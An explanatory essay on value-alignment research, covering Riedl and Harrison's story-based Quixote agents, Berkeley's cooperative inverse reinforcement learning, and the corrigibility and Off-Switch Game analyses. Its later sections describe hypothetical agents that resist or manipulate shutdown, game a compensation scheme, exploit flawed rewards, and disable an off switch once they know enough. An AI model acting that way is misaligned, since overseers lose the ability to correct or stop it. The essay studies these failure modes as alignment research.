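Researchers in interactive narrative already knew that programs make mistakes when they lack knowledge people leave unspoken. Tale-Spin's hungry bear ate the beehive because nobody had told the program how bears normally get honey. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), worried that a robot sent to fetch a prescription drug could make a similar mistake and steal it, because stealing takes the fewest steps. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) proposed that a machine could learn how to behave from stories.

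Riedl and Harrison define an intelligent agent as value-aligned if it "can only pursue goals that are beneficial to humans". They add that successful alignment should ensure that an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, cannot harm people intentionally or by accident. Programmers can't list everything such a machine should avoid, so it has to learn values. Riedl and Harrison hypothesize that a machine able to read and understand a culture's stories can learn the values that the culture holds tacitly.

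Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, calls this "machine enculturation" and includes customs and etiquette in it along with values. He points out that stories have an advantage over watching people because they can include a character's thoughts. The robot that watched the letter carrier go round the flower bed could not tell whether she was sparing the flowers or enjoying the walk, but a story about her could include her reason. However, writers leave out whatever their readers already know. A news report of a bank robbery gives the details that make it unusual, so a machine that read thousands of reports might never learn what nearly all bank robberies have in common.

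### From stories to a plot graph

Riedl's group had already built a system, Scheherazade, that gets round this by asking people for typical stories. According to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which helped fund the project, it can handle any topic on which people broadly agree about the main events, even if they disagree about the order. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used 60 stories about a bank robbery the group had collected this way from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had to write simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns, and to call the robber John and the bank teller Sally. In one of the stories, John shows Sally his gun, takes the money and leaves, and the police catch him after she calls them.

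Scheherazade groups sentences with similar meanings into events, so "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pointed a gun at Sally" would probably count as the same event. It discards sentences that fit no group, which removes many of the storytellers' errors and digressions. It then compares the events in pairs. It records a precedence relation if one event usually comes before the other, and mutual exclusion if the two never occur in the same story.

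The result is a plot graph, which consists of a set of events *E*, a set of precedence relations *P* and a set of mutual exclusions *M*. It may also mark some events as optional. In a plot graph for the prescription errand, withdrawing money would come before paying, and buying a strong drug would exclude buying a weak one. Visiting the bank and visiting the doctor might have no relation, so a story could put them in either order.

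A plot graph therefore permits far more stories than people wrote. Ten events with no relations between them could occur in more than 3.6 million orders. The 60 robbery stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations on one another.

### From the plot graph to rewards

Quixote, the system that Riedl and Harrison added to Scheherazade, expands the plot graph into a "trajectory tree". Each path from the root to the end of a branch is one complete story that the graph permits. As the agent acts, Quixote tracks the agent's position on the tree and includes it in what the agent perceives.

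The tree serves as the agent's memory. A standard reinforcement learner chooses its next action based only on its current situation, so without the tree it could not track which parts of the story it had completed. If entering a building earned a reward, the agent might walk in and out of the bank forever to collect more. With the tree, entering the bank earns a reward only when it is the next event in a story.

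Quixote's reward function gives the agent a fixed number of points for an action that takes it to the next event on the tree, and subtracts 1 point for any other action. Quixote can also multiply the fixed number by the event's importance (the share of stories that include it). Through reinforcement learning, the agent then learns the steps the storytellers left out, such as how to walk from the bank to the pharmacy. Harrison and Riedl had no general method for choosing the fixed number. They used 10 points in one experiment and 2 in another because those values worked.

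They distinguish this from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains or reproduces people's behaviour. Quixote treats the stories as defining a space of acceptable behaviour, and the agent may choose whichever story in that space suits its surroundings. But the reward depends only on which events happen and in what order. The characters' reasons, which Riedl counted among the advantages of stories, affect the reward only if a storyteller's sentence about them becomes an event.

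### The pharmacy errand

Georgia Tech's press release on the paper (2016) describes a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. It can rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacist or wait in line. The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration, though the story column follows Harrison and Riedl's rule. An agent rewarded for speed gets 10 points for arriving home with the drug and loses 1 point for every step. The other agent learns from stories, and all the storytellers mention each step of the honest errand except waiting in line, which half of them mention.

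| Step | Points for speed | Points from stories |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Honest errand* | | |
| Go to the bank | −1 | 10 |
| Withdraw money | −1 | 10 |
| Go to the pharmacy | −1 | 10 |
| Wait in line | −1 | 5 |
| Pay for the drug | −1 | 10 |
| Go home | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **4** | **55** |
| *Theft* | | |
| Go to the pharmacy | −1 | −1 |
| Take the drug | −1 | −1 |
| Go home | 9 | −1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **−3** |

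The agent rewarded for speed steals, because stealing earns 7 points and paying earns only 4. The story-trained agent would earn nothing by going straight to the pharmacy, because the characters in every story visit the bank first, and it would then fall further behind with each step. It also waits in line, because waiting earns 5 points and cutting in earns none.

That last result depends on what the storytellers happened to mention. If none of them had mentioned the queue, the agent would lose 1 point for waiting, so it would push to the front and then pay. This is the problem of unspoken knowledge that worried Riedl, and asking for typical stories only partly solves it.

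*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), a companion paper, describes the actual experiment, which had no queue. The setting is Pharmacy World, a simulated grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home a drug, preferably the strong one, which it can buy only with money and a prescription. To get a prescription, it must be examined at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination has a one in four chance of failing. It can always buy a weak drug without a prescription, and it can steal whatever it needs.

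After 200,000 practice errands, the agent had learned to go to the clinic, then the bank, and then the pharmacy to buy the strong drug. If the clinic did not give it a prescription, it still collected its money but tried the doctor before going to the pharmacy. If both examinations failed, which should happen about once in 16 errands, it bought the weak drug, and it never stole. Harrison and Riedl checked the learned behaviour against the plot graph and found that all three courses of action fell within it.

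The experiment shows that a reward function made from a plot graph can make an agent follow that graph. It provides little evidence about learning from stories, because Harrison and Riedl drew the graph by hand and generated the 213 stories from it. They also matched the 827 points on the resulting tree to situations in Pharmacy World by hand. They did not report training an agent on the simpler reward to see whether it would steal. Their reasoning that it would is sound, because stealing takes fewer steps.

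### A bank robbery learned from real stories

Later in 2016 Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote on the 60 human-written stories about the bank robbery. *Learning From Stories* describes Robbery World, a simulation with 97 possible actions in which one learner controls John, Sally and the police. This time they also trained agents without stories. When the learner earned its reward only for ending the scenario, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When it earned the reward for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out without dealing with anyone. Both results were efficient but unlike what people expect of a bank robbery.

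Quixote had to match events in the stories to actions in the simulation. It turned each sentence and each action's label into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. For each event and action, it then averaged the similarity between the action's list and the lists for the sentences describing the event. If the average passed a threshold, the event and action counted as the same. Quixote dropped any event that matched no action, so the choice of threshold greatly affected how many stories remained.

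| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Points on the tree | What the agent learned |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Nearly the same robbery as with matches made by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | A robbery in which showing the gun counts as many different events |

In every case the agent's behaviour was "consistent", which Harrison and Riedl define as following one of the plots used to train it. This standard was too weak at the lowest threshold, where Quixote matched events to actions that had little to do with them and John could advance through much of the story by repeatedly showing Sally his gun. For example, no action in the simulation corresponded to "John sees Sally", but the system had to accept any match above the threshold. Harrison and Riedl acknowledge that most people would find the result unnatural, though they did not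 ask anyone to judge it.

A bank robbery is an awkward example for a method meant to teach good values. The same kind of reward function that stops an agent from stealing in the pharmacy teaches an agent to rob the bank. Georgia Tech's press release says that Quixote learns to act like the protagonist of a story, but the protagonist here is John, the robber. *Learning From Stories* presents the system as a way for people who cannot program to create believable game characters, and a convincing robber serves that purpose. As a test of value alignment, the robbery shows that Quixote teaches agents to do what people expect in a given kind of story, whether or not they approve of it.

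### Understanding values and acting on them

Riedl and Harrison's definition concerns general intelligence, but Riedl said in the press release that Quixote best suits robots that have a limited purpose and need to deal with people to achieve it. He called it a "primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* adds that Quixote works best when the robot's job closely resembles the stories. This is because the tree covers one kind of errand, so an agent trained to fetch a prescription would get no guidance from it on returning a library book.

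The paper warns that a general intelligence equal to or greater than ours "may not understand the impact that its behaviors will have on humans". In an interview for Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, Riedl said he did not believe in scenarios where AIs rise up and decide that people are bad for them. He thought an AI would do harm because it did not understand what harm was. He therefore accepted the part of Bostrom's argument about flawed goals but rejected the part about takeover.

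His explanation of the danger is almost the opposite of MIRI's. Soares's machine for curing cancer might kidnap people even though it understood its makers perfectly. In Soares's view, more stories would teach the machine more about human norms without giving it any reason to follow them. Yudkowsky and Soares have since applied the same distinction to chatbots. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that chatbots' knowledge of right and wrong has no straightforward connection to their behavior.

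Quixote partly avoids this objection because it turns the stories into the agent's reward function, which is the only thing the agent learns to pursue, rather than just giving the agent information about how people behave. In this narrow sense, the agent does "care" about following the story. The objection applies more strongly to the hypothesis in the paper's abstract, that a machine that understands stories can learn their values, because the hypothesis does not explain how the machine would come to act on those values. Quixote provides that connection only for simple agents whose designers control the reward function.

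Another of MIRI's concerns, that an agent will exploit a flawed reward, applies directly to Quixote. John's gun in Robbery World shows the same problem, in a harmless form, as the mechanical dolls that would satisfy Hibbard's happiness recogniser. The reward approximated the story poorly, and the agent found an action that scored well but made little sense as part of a robbery. Better language processing would fix that flaw, but MIRI expected a more capable agent to find others.

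In remarks that a LessWrong user quoted in *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and that it "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories. The reward function supports this description. The agent loses 1 point for theft, the same as for a step in the wrong direction, so it avoids theft only because honesty scores higher. In the illustration above, if the bank were 60 steps further away, the honest errand would total −5 points and theft would still total −3, so the agent would steal.

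Riedl and Harrison acknowledged that value alignment might not prevent all harm, but wrote that an enculturated machine would avoid "psychotic-appearing behavior" except in the most extreme circumstances, according to The Next Web's *Researchers are teaching robots to be good* (2016). They also count some freedom to depart from the stories as an advantage, since an agent may face a situation that no storyteller imagined. But the method offers the least protection in extreme circumstances, which matter most to anyone worried about very capable machines.

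Riedl later gave up the strict standard that he and Harrison had set for success in 2016. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, he distinguished strong value alignment, which keeps robots from harming people intentionally or unintentionally, from a weak form in which robots share our values and behave accordingly. He thought the strong form, which is very close to the 2016 standard, was nearly impossible and the weak form was more reasonable.

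At the same workshop he distinguished AI ethics, which concerns the proper use of AI in society, from ethical AI, which concerns making the systems themselves safer to use. He put his own work under ethical AI. When an audience member asked whether the robot or its owner would be responsible for the stolen medicine, he said this was why the legal system needed a role.

### Whose stories

Riedl treats values largely as the conventions of a particular culture. He told the National Academies workshop that different cultures would need different agents, which raises the question of who decides what an agent reads. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist whom Vice interviewed, called this a political question and thought some filtering was unavoidable. Riedl disliked filtering because a curator claims to know better than all of society what is right. He preferred to include everything available, from the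 Bible to science fiction and stories about anti-heroes, so the machine could find a society's average behaviour.

Riedl's proposal is very different from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which depends on people's idealised wishes. Riedl's relies on how people behave now, as their stories portray it. It is much easier to program, but it preserves whatever is wrong with average behaviour. Stories are also a biased record of that behaviour because, as Riedl points out, people mostly tell them about unusual events.

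Even complete stories might contain too little detail for some tasks. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) objects that they may not describe sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. Quixote leaves such details for the agent to learn by trial and error. This works when the agent only has to learn how to walk between two buildings, but a story about driving would leave out most of the actions that can hurt someone.

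### Press coverage and LessWrong

Journalists covered the paper quickly. Georgia Tech's press release opened with fears that robots might choose to harm people, and Vice began its article by contrasting Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" with Riedl's lack of alarm. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported that robots could learn the right way to behave in an infinite number of scenarios, far beyond anything Riedl and Harrison had tested. Riedl was more restrained in Science Friday's *How do you teach a robot right from wrong?*, saying the work was still at a simpler stage because understanding stories is hard. He hoped that a computer might one day work out a society's values from all its books, films and television.

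The work got little attention on LessWrong, where a user posted the abstract and Riedl's comments and received only a few replies. The longest reply proposed teaching an AI the way people teach children, starting with simple moral tales and adding morally complicated stories only once it had a settled sense of right and wrong. Another reader asked what it would mean for an AI to be traumatised, and someone joked about the machine getting an idea from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Nobody asked whether a machine that understood the stories would adopt their values, although Soares had published MIRI's argument on that point a year earlier.

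By comparison, Slashdot's *Robots Could Learn Human Values By Reading Stories, Research Suggests* (2016) drew 85 comments. Slashdot is a general technology site with a different readership, so the numbers do not prove that LessWrong was uninterested in academic work. The content of the replies is better evidence, because none of the readers connected the abstract to MIRI's research, even though it was about value alignment and artificial general intelligence. Soares had a paper at the same workshop as Riedl and Harrison, according to dblp's list of the workshop's papers, *AI, Ethics, and Society* (2016).

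### From stories to norms

The group later moved away from teaching an agent one errand at a time. *Learning norms from stories* (2020) uses *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so its examples come already labeled. The researchers trained several models to classify descriptions of situations as normative, meaning in line with social norms, or non-normative. Such models can classify situations that no plot graph covers, whereas Quixote could only check whether an action came next in a known story.

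*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, which first appeared in 2021 and was published in a journal in 2024, connects such a classifier to a reinforcement learning agent. The agent receives its usual reward for completing a task, while the classifier rates how normative its actions are. The researchers combined the two through "policy shaping", in which advice directly changes the agent's choice of action.

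A common form of policy shaping multiplies the two sets of preferences. Suppose the task alone would lead an agent to steal the drug with probability 0.7 and pay for it with probability 0.3, while the classifier gives stealing 0.1 and paying 0.9. The products are 0.07 and 0.27. Rescaled to sum to 1, they make the agent pay about 79% of the time, even though the task still favors stealing.

The researchers built three text-based games in which the task and the norms conflict in different ways, and concluded that policy shaping was well suited to balancing them. They also favoured the approach because demonstrations and people's judgements are expensive to collect, and a classifier trained in advance lets an agent start with some idea of acceptable behaviour.

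Riedl also returned to game characters in *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote. A program builds one graph of the facts in an example story and another of the facts in the agent's world, and the agent earns extra reward as its world comes to resemble the story's. People could see the difference in how the agents behaved, and *Story Shaping* reports that the agents still completed their tasks.

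The most recent work in this line, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), offers three sets of images and texts from the comic strip for training such models. It argues that models trained on large crowdsourced collections have often performed poorly in practice, and that the solution is a carefully chosen, high-quality collection made specifically to convey values. In 2016 Riedl had been uncomfortable with letting a curator decide what a machine should read, but this corpus relies on choices already made by the editors of a children's comic strip.

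## Berkeley's work on robots that are unsure what people want

Harrison and Riedl turned stories into a reward function and had their agent maximise it. Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it was a mistake to give a machine any fixed reward function. They wanted a robot whose only aim is to do what a person wants, but which starts out unsure what that is and so has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

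Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who did much of this work as a doctoral student, came to it from robotics. Toward the end of his first year, his adviser returned from a sabbatical and began talking about value alignment and existential risk. About a year later, Hadfield-Menell made value alignment his main subject. He gave this account in a 2018 podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on existential risk. His three advisers were Russell, the human-robot interaction researcher Anca Dragan and the robot learning researcher Pieter Abbeel. He did not say which of them had been away, but it was probably Russell, with whom he first worked on the problem. If so, a professor who had known the rationalists' arguments for years introduced him to the subject.

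Hadfield-Menell described wrong objectives as partly "a bug in the theory". The standard mathematics of AI begins with an objective already supplied, and he thought this had led the field to overlook how hard it is to supply the right one. Russell made the same complaint about economics, statistics and control theory in a talk at MIRI's 2016 colloquium. His slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, reduce the Berkeley programme to three ideas. The robot's only objective is to realise human values as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what those values are, and human behaviour is its best source of information about them. He also replied "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that" to people who saw no cause for concern because we can just switch a machine off.

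That year, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with philanthropic grants. Its aim was to turn AI research toward systems provably beneficial to people. Its best-known proposal is the one in his slides. CHAI's researchers used the same mathematics to study both household robots and superintelligence.

### A game with one reward function

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal definition of the value alignment problem. They began with two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first, which Russell had noted, is that the robot would come to want coffee for itself. They fixed this by making the person's reward the robot's permanent objective. The second, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But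 making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask about the button with the steam symbol.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) therefore treats the person as a player in a game. The game consists of:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- *A*<sup>H</sup> and *A*<sup>R</sup>, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
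- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>), the probability that the next state is *s*′, given the present state and both actions;
- Θ, the possible values of a reward parameter θ;
- *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ), the reward that both players receive;
- *P*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>0</sub>, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each θ; and
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

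Both players know *P*<sub>0</sub>, but only the human sees θ, which she learns when the game begins. At each step they both see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. In the letter carrier example, θ would be the cost *c* she assigns to stepping on the flowers. The robot has to act well without knowing *c*, and she has to allow for the robot's ignorance. Their shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody has programmed either of them to do so.

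Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that one can find the best pair of strategies by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is θ. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its own beliefs about θ. This makes the problem much easier than most games with hidden information, but still hard. The proof also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

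### Why experts make poor teachers

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses an example about office supplies to prove that, in some of the games it defines, a person teaching a robot by demonstration does better by not behaving like an expert. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot begins by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

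Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, so the total is 51, about 4 more than if she makes two staples.

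By the same calculation, when θ is below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better up to about 0.554. An expert would choose one of each only at exactly 0.5, so a robot that assumes it is watching an expert gives its user a reason to act differently from one.

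The researchers tested this on a larger problem, in which a simulated robot moved around a grid. For the first half of each run, the "human" steered while the robot watched. The robot then started again from a random square and acted alone. The reward for a square depended on its distance from 3 fixed points in one version and 10 in the other. Each point had a weight between −1 and 1, which the robot had to infer. The researchers tried each version with 500 random sets of weights.

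They compared two ways of steering. The expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, which taught the robot little besides where that square was. The instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to show the robot what a typical path would look like under the true weights. If there were two good areas, for example, it visited both. The robot used an ordinary IRL algorithm in both cases. After the instructive demonstrations, it lost less reward from not knowing the true weights, and it made smaller errors in estimating the rewards and in predicting behaviour. All three differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001). For both kinds of error, the advantage was larger with 3 points than with 10, perhaps because 3 are easier to teach.

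The experiments, however, used a program in place of human participants. The program had information about which learning algorithm the robot was using. The results show that teaching would help if people taught this way, but real users know much less about the robot's methods.

### A robot that expects to be taught

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a larger Berkeley group (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) tried to make the human in the game more realistic, using a model from research on how people teach one another. A "pedagogic" human chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a "pragmatic" robot interprets her actions with this in mind. She also makes mistakes, following the same formula as the letter carrier, with a number β setting how reliably she chooses well.

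Their test was a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. The human wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only the salad needs spinach, and only the soup needs puréed tomatoes, which the robot has to make because she cannot. On her second turn, she waits. A robot using standard IRL learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. Seeing the same behavior, the pragmatic robot works out that she would have added the spinach if she had wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

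Fisac and colleagues then computed how often the person and the robot would cook the right dish when there were four recipes and the robot started with no information about which one the person wanted.

| How reliably the human chooses well | Standard IRL | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poorly (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly well (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Well (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
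| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The simulated human followed the same model that the robot used to interpret her, so these figures measure how well the method works when its model of human psychology is right, not how often a real cook would get her soup. Two perfect reasoners can also misunderstand each other if they expect different conventions. If she can press a blue or a red button, pressing blue could mean the blue object or the red one, and either convention works if both of them expect it. Fisac and colleagues noted that people usually settle on the obvious convention, and left the question of how a robot should do so to later work.

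Another obstacle was the amount of computation needed to solve these games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced it by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. They could then solve games with more possible rewards and more actions.

All of this work is recognisably human-robot interaction research, but Fisac and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about a kitchen, introduced it with the long-term problem of making highly autonomous AI absorb human values. They called the short-term and long-term challenges "inherently coupled". Their framing is much closer to MIRI's than Riedl's is, though it covers only the problem of flawed goals. The Berkeley group studied machines that resist correction through a problem that MIRI had posed.

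### The shutdown problem

MIRI announced the problem of corrigibility on 18 October 2014, calling it "a new problem area in Friendly AI research" (*New paper*, 2014). Three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote the paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which appeared at an AAAI workshop in Texas the following January. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. At a minimum, it must let them change it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive them, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must make sure that any new systems it builds are correctable too.

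They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a goal for normal operation, which may be flawed, and a separate goal that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent

1. shuts down when someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent that,
3. has no incentive to cause it,
4. builds other agents only if they obey the button as well, and
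5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Simply choosing a reward for shutdown does not work. If an agent expects 10 points from normal operation and 2 from shutting down, it will give up several points to keep people away from the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 20, it will try to get its programmers to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Armstrong's remedy, "utility indifference", gives the agent the same utility when someone presses the button as it would have expected if nobody had. The agent then has no reason to give up any utility to make a press more or less likely, but it also has no reason to give up any to make its machinery obey the button. If it is writing software for a fleet of bulldozers and including a stop command would take slightly more effort, it leaves the command out.

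The compensation also causes a stranger failure. Suppose the agent will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects to earn 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected earnings without a press would be 10, and so would the compensation after tails. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it gets 10 either way. Soares and colleagues found no combination of goals that met all five conditions, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether.

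They also considered making the agent uncertain about its own goal, which would become Berkeley's answer, and rejected the idea in a paragraph. Their example was an agent that must maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans but has to find out what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the rule it uses to choose between the drugs.

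### The Off-Switch Game

In late 2016, the four researchers who had proposed CIRL took up the shutdown problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They described their model as similar in spirit to that of Soares and colleagues, but objected that the earlier approach could at best make a robot indifferent to being switched off. They wanted the robot to have a positive reason to leave its off switch working.

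In their game, a robot is considering a plan that is worth *U* to a human. Only the human knows *U*. The robot can carry out the plan without asking her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

If she is rational, she allows the plan when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore gives her the better of *U* and 0 in every case, and on average it is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. Without her, the robot has to make one choice for all cases, and the best it can get is max(E[*U*], 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either:

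E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The two sides are equal only if the robot is already sure whether the plan is good or bad. If it thinks both are possible, waiting is strictly better.

For example, suppose the robot believes that *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, she allows the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 6 over acting at once by leaving its switch in working order, because she knows more than it does about whether the plan is good.

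This depends on the robot treating her decision as information. If the switch were a random event such as a lightning strike, waiting would only give it an average of *U* and 0, which can never beat the better of the two. A page on Arbital illustrates the difference with a robot that has to deliver a parcel and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants it at home and a 40% chance that he wants it at the office. If the robot adopts its best guess as its goal, it will take a detour to avoid him, because he might tell it to go to the office instead. If its goal is to deliver the parcel wherever he wants it, it will go out of its way to meet him, because doing so raises its chance of success from 60% to 100%.

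The result weakens when people make mistakes or the robot becomes confident. The table continues the example, with plans still worth +10 or −20. In the last column, the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who errs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
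| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting without it, but the advantage of waiting falls from 6 to zero as the robot becomes certain that its action is good. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot should act without consulting her once it is about 95% sure. At 70%, it would have reason to do so only if she were wrong nearly half the time.

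Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which people rarely go wrong when much is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she allows the plan, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the plan gets better. The first term is therefore large when the robot is unsure and she is discerning. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is the loss her overruling would cause if she did it at random. When the second term is larger, the robot should not wait. According to the paper, not waiting is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

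Designers also cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, a robot with too much doubt was less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell later compared such a robot to Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Word that kept asking people whether they wanted help and always went away when they said no.

In the podcast he called the game "a simple model of an existential risk setting", so the Berkeley group almost certainly shared this part of the rationalists' framing. Other researchers soon took up the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated it as a standard game of incomplete information, in which "Nature" picks the human's utility before play begins.

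### What if the robot is wrong about what it doesn't know?

MIRI funded one of the most detailed replies, Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). Carey argued that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the programmers having specified the robot's uncertainty correctly. His counterexamples use a version of Berkeley's mathematics.

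In the simplest example, a robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects at least 2 from the risky plan whatever θ is, so it chooses that plan no matter what the human tells it about θ. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50, lowering her average by 2.5. She can get at most 2 in the other 95% of cases, so her average result is negative whatever she does.

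An off switch does not help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey. If the programmers wire the switch so that it always works, the human can ask for the safe plan and shut the robot down if it does anything else. She then gets 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot finds a way around the switch, it will use it, and the losses return. Carey recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, together with a value-learning system that has a slight incentive to keep the module. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

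Carey's criticism does not refute the theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. His point was that a robot with sound beliefs least needs an off switch. Hadfield-Menell came close to agreeing. By 2018 he was saying that designers will almost never list everything people care about, and that this is a strong reason to want a robot to listen even when, by its own estimates, it shouldn't. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, which he had worked on with the student Smitha Milli, also found that a robot becomes overconfident and disobeys too often if it assumes people care about only a few things.

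Another Berkeley project, *Inverse Reward Design*, tried to make robots robust to some of these mistakes. Suppose a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will collect gold while crossing dirt and grass, and the robot then meets a kind of ground the designer never considered. The robot infers what the designer had in mind when writing the function, rather than taking it literally, and concludes that it may not be a reliable guide to the new ground. This addresses omissions, but it would not catch a sign error in the robot's own reasoning.

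### Fully updated deference

The other objection from MIRI's side applies even if the robot is programmed correctly. The robot in the Off-Switch Game defers because the human knows something that it doesn't. But it could also disable the switch, study her until it knows what she knows, and then act. In the example above, this is worth 7, the same as waiting for a human who never errs. If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth only 5.7, and the robot does better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed this out themselves. They wrote that an important limitation of their model was that the robot's only source of information was whether the human pressed the switch.

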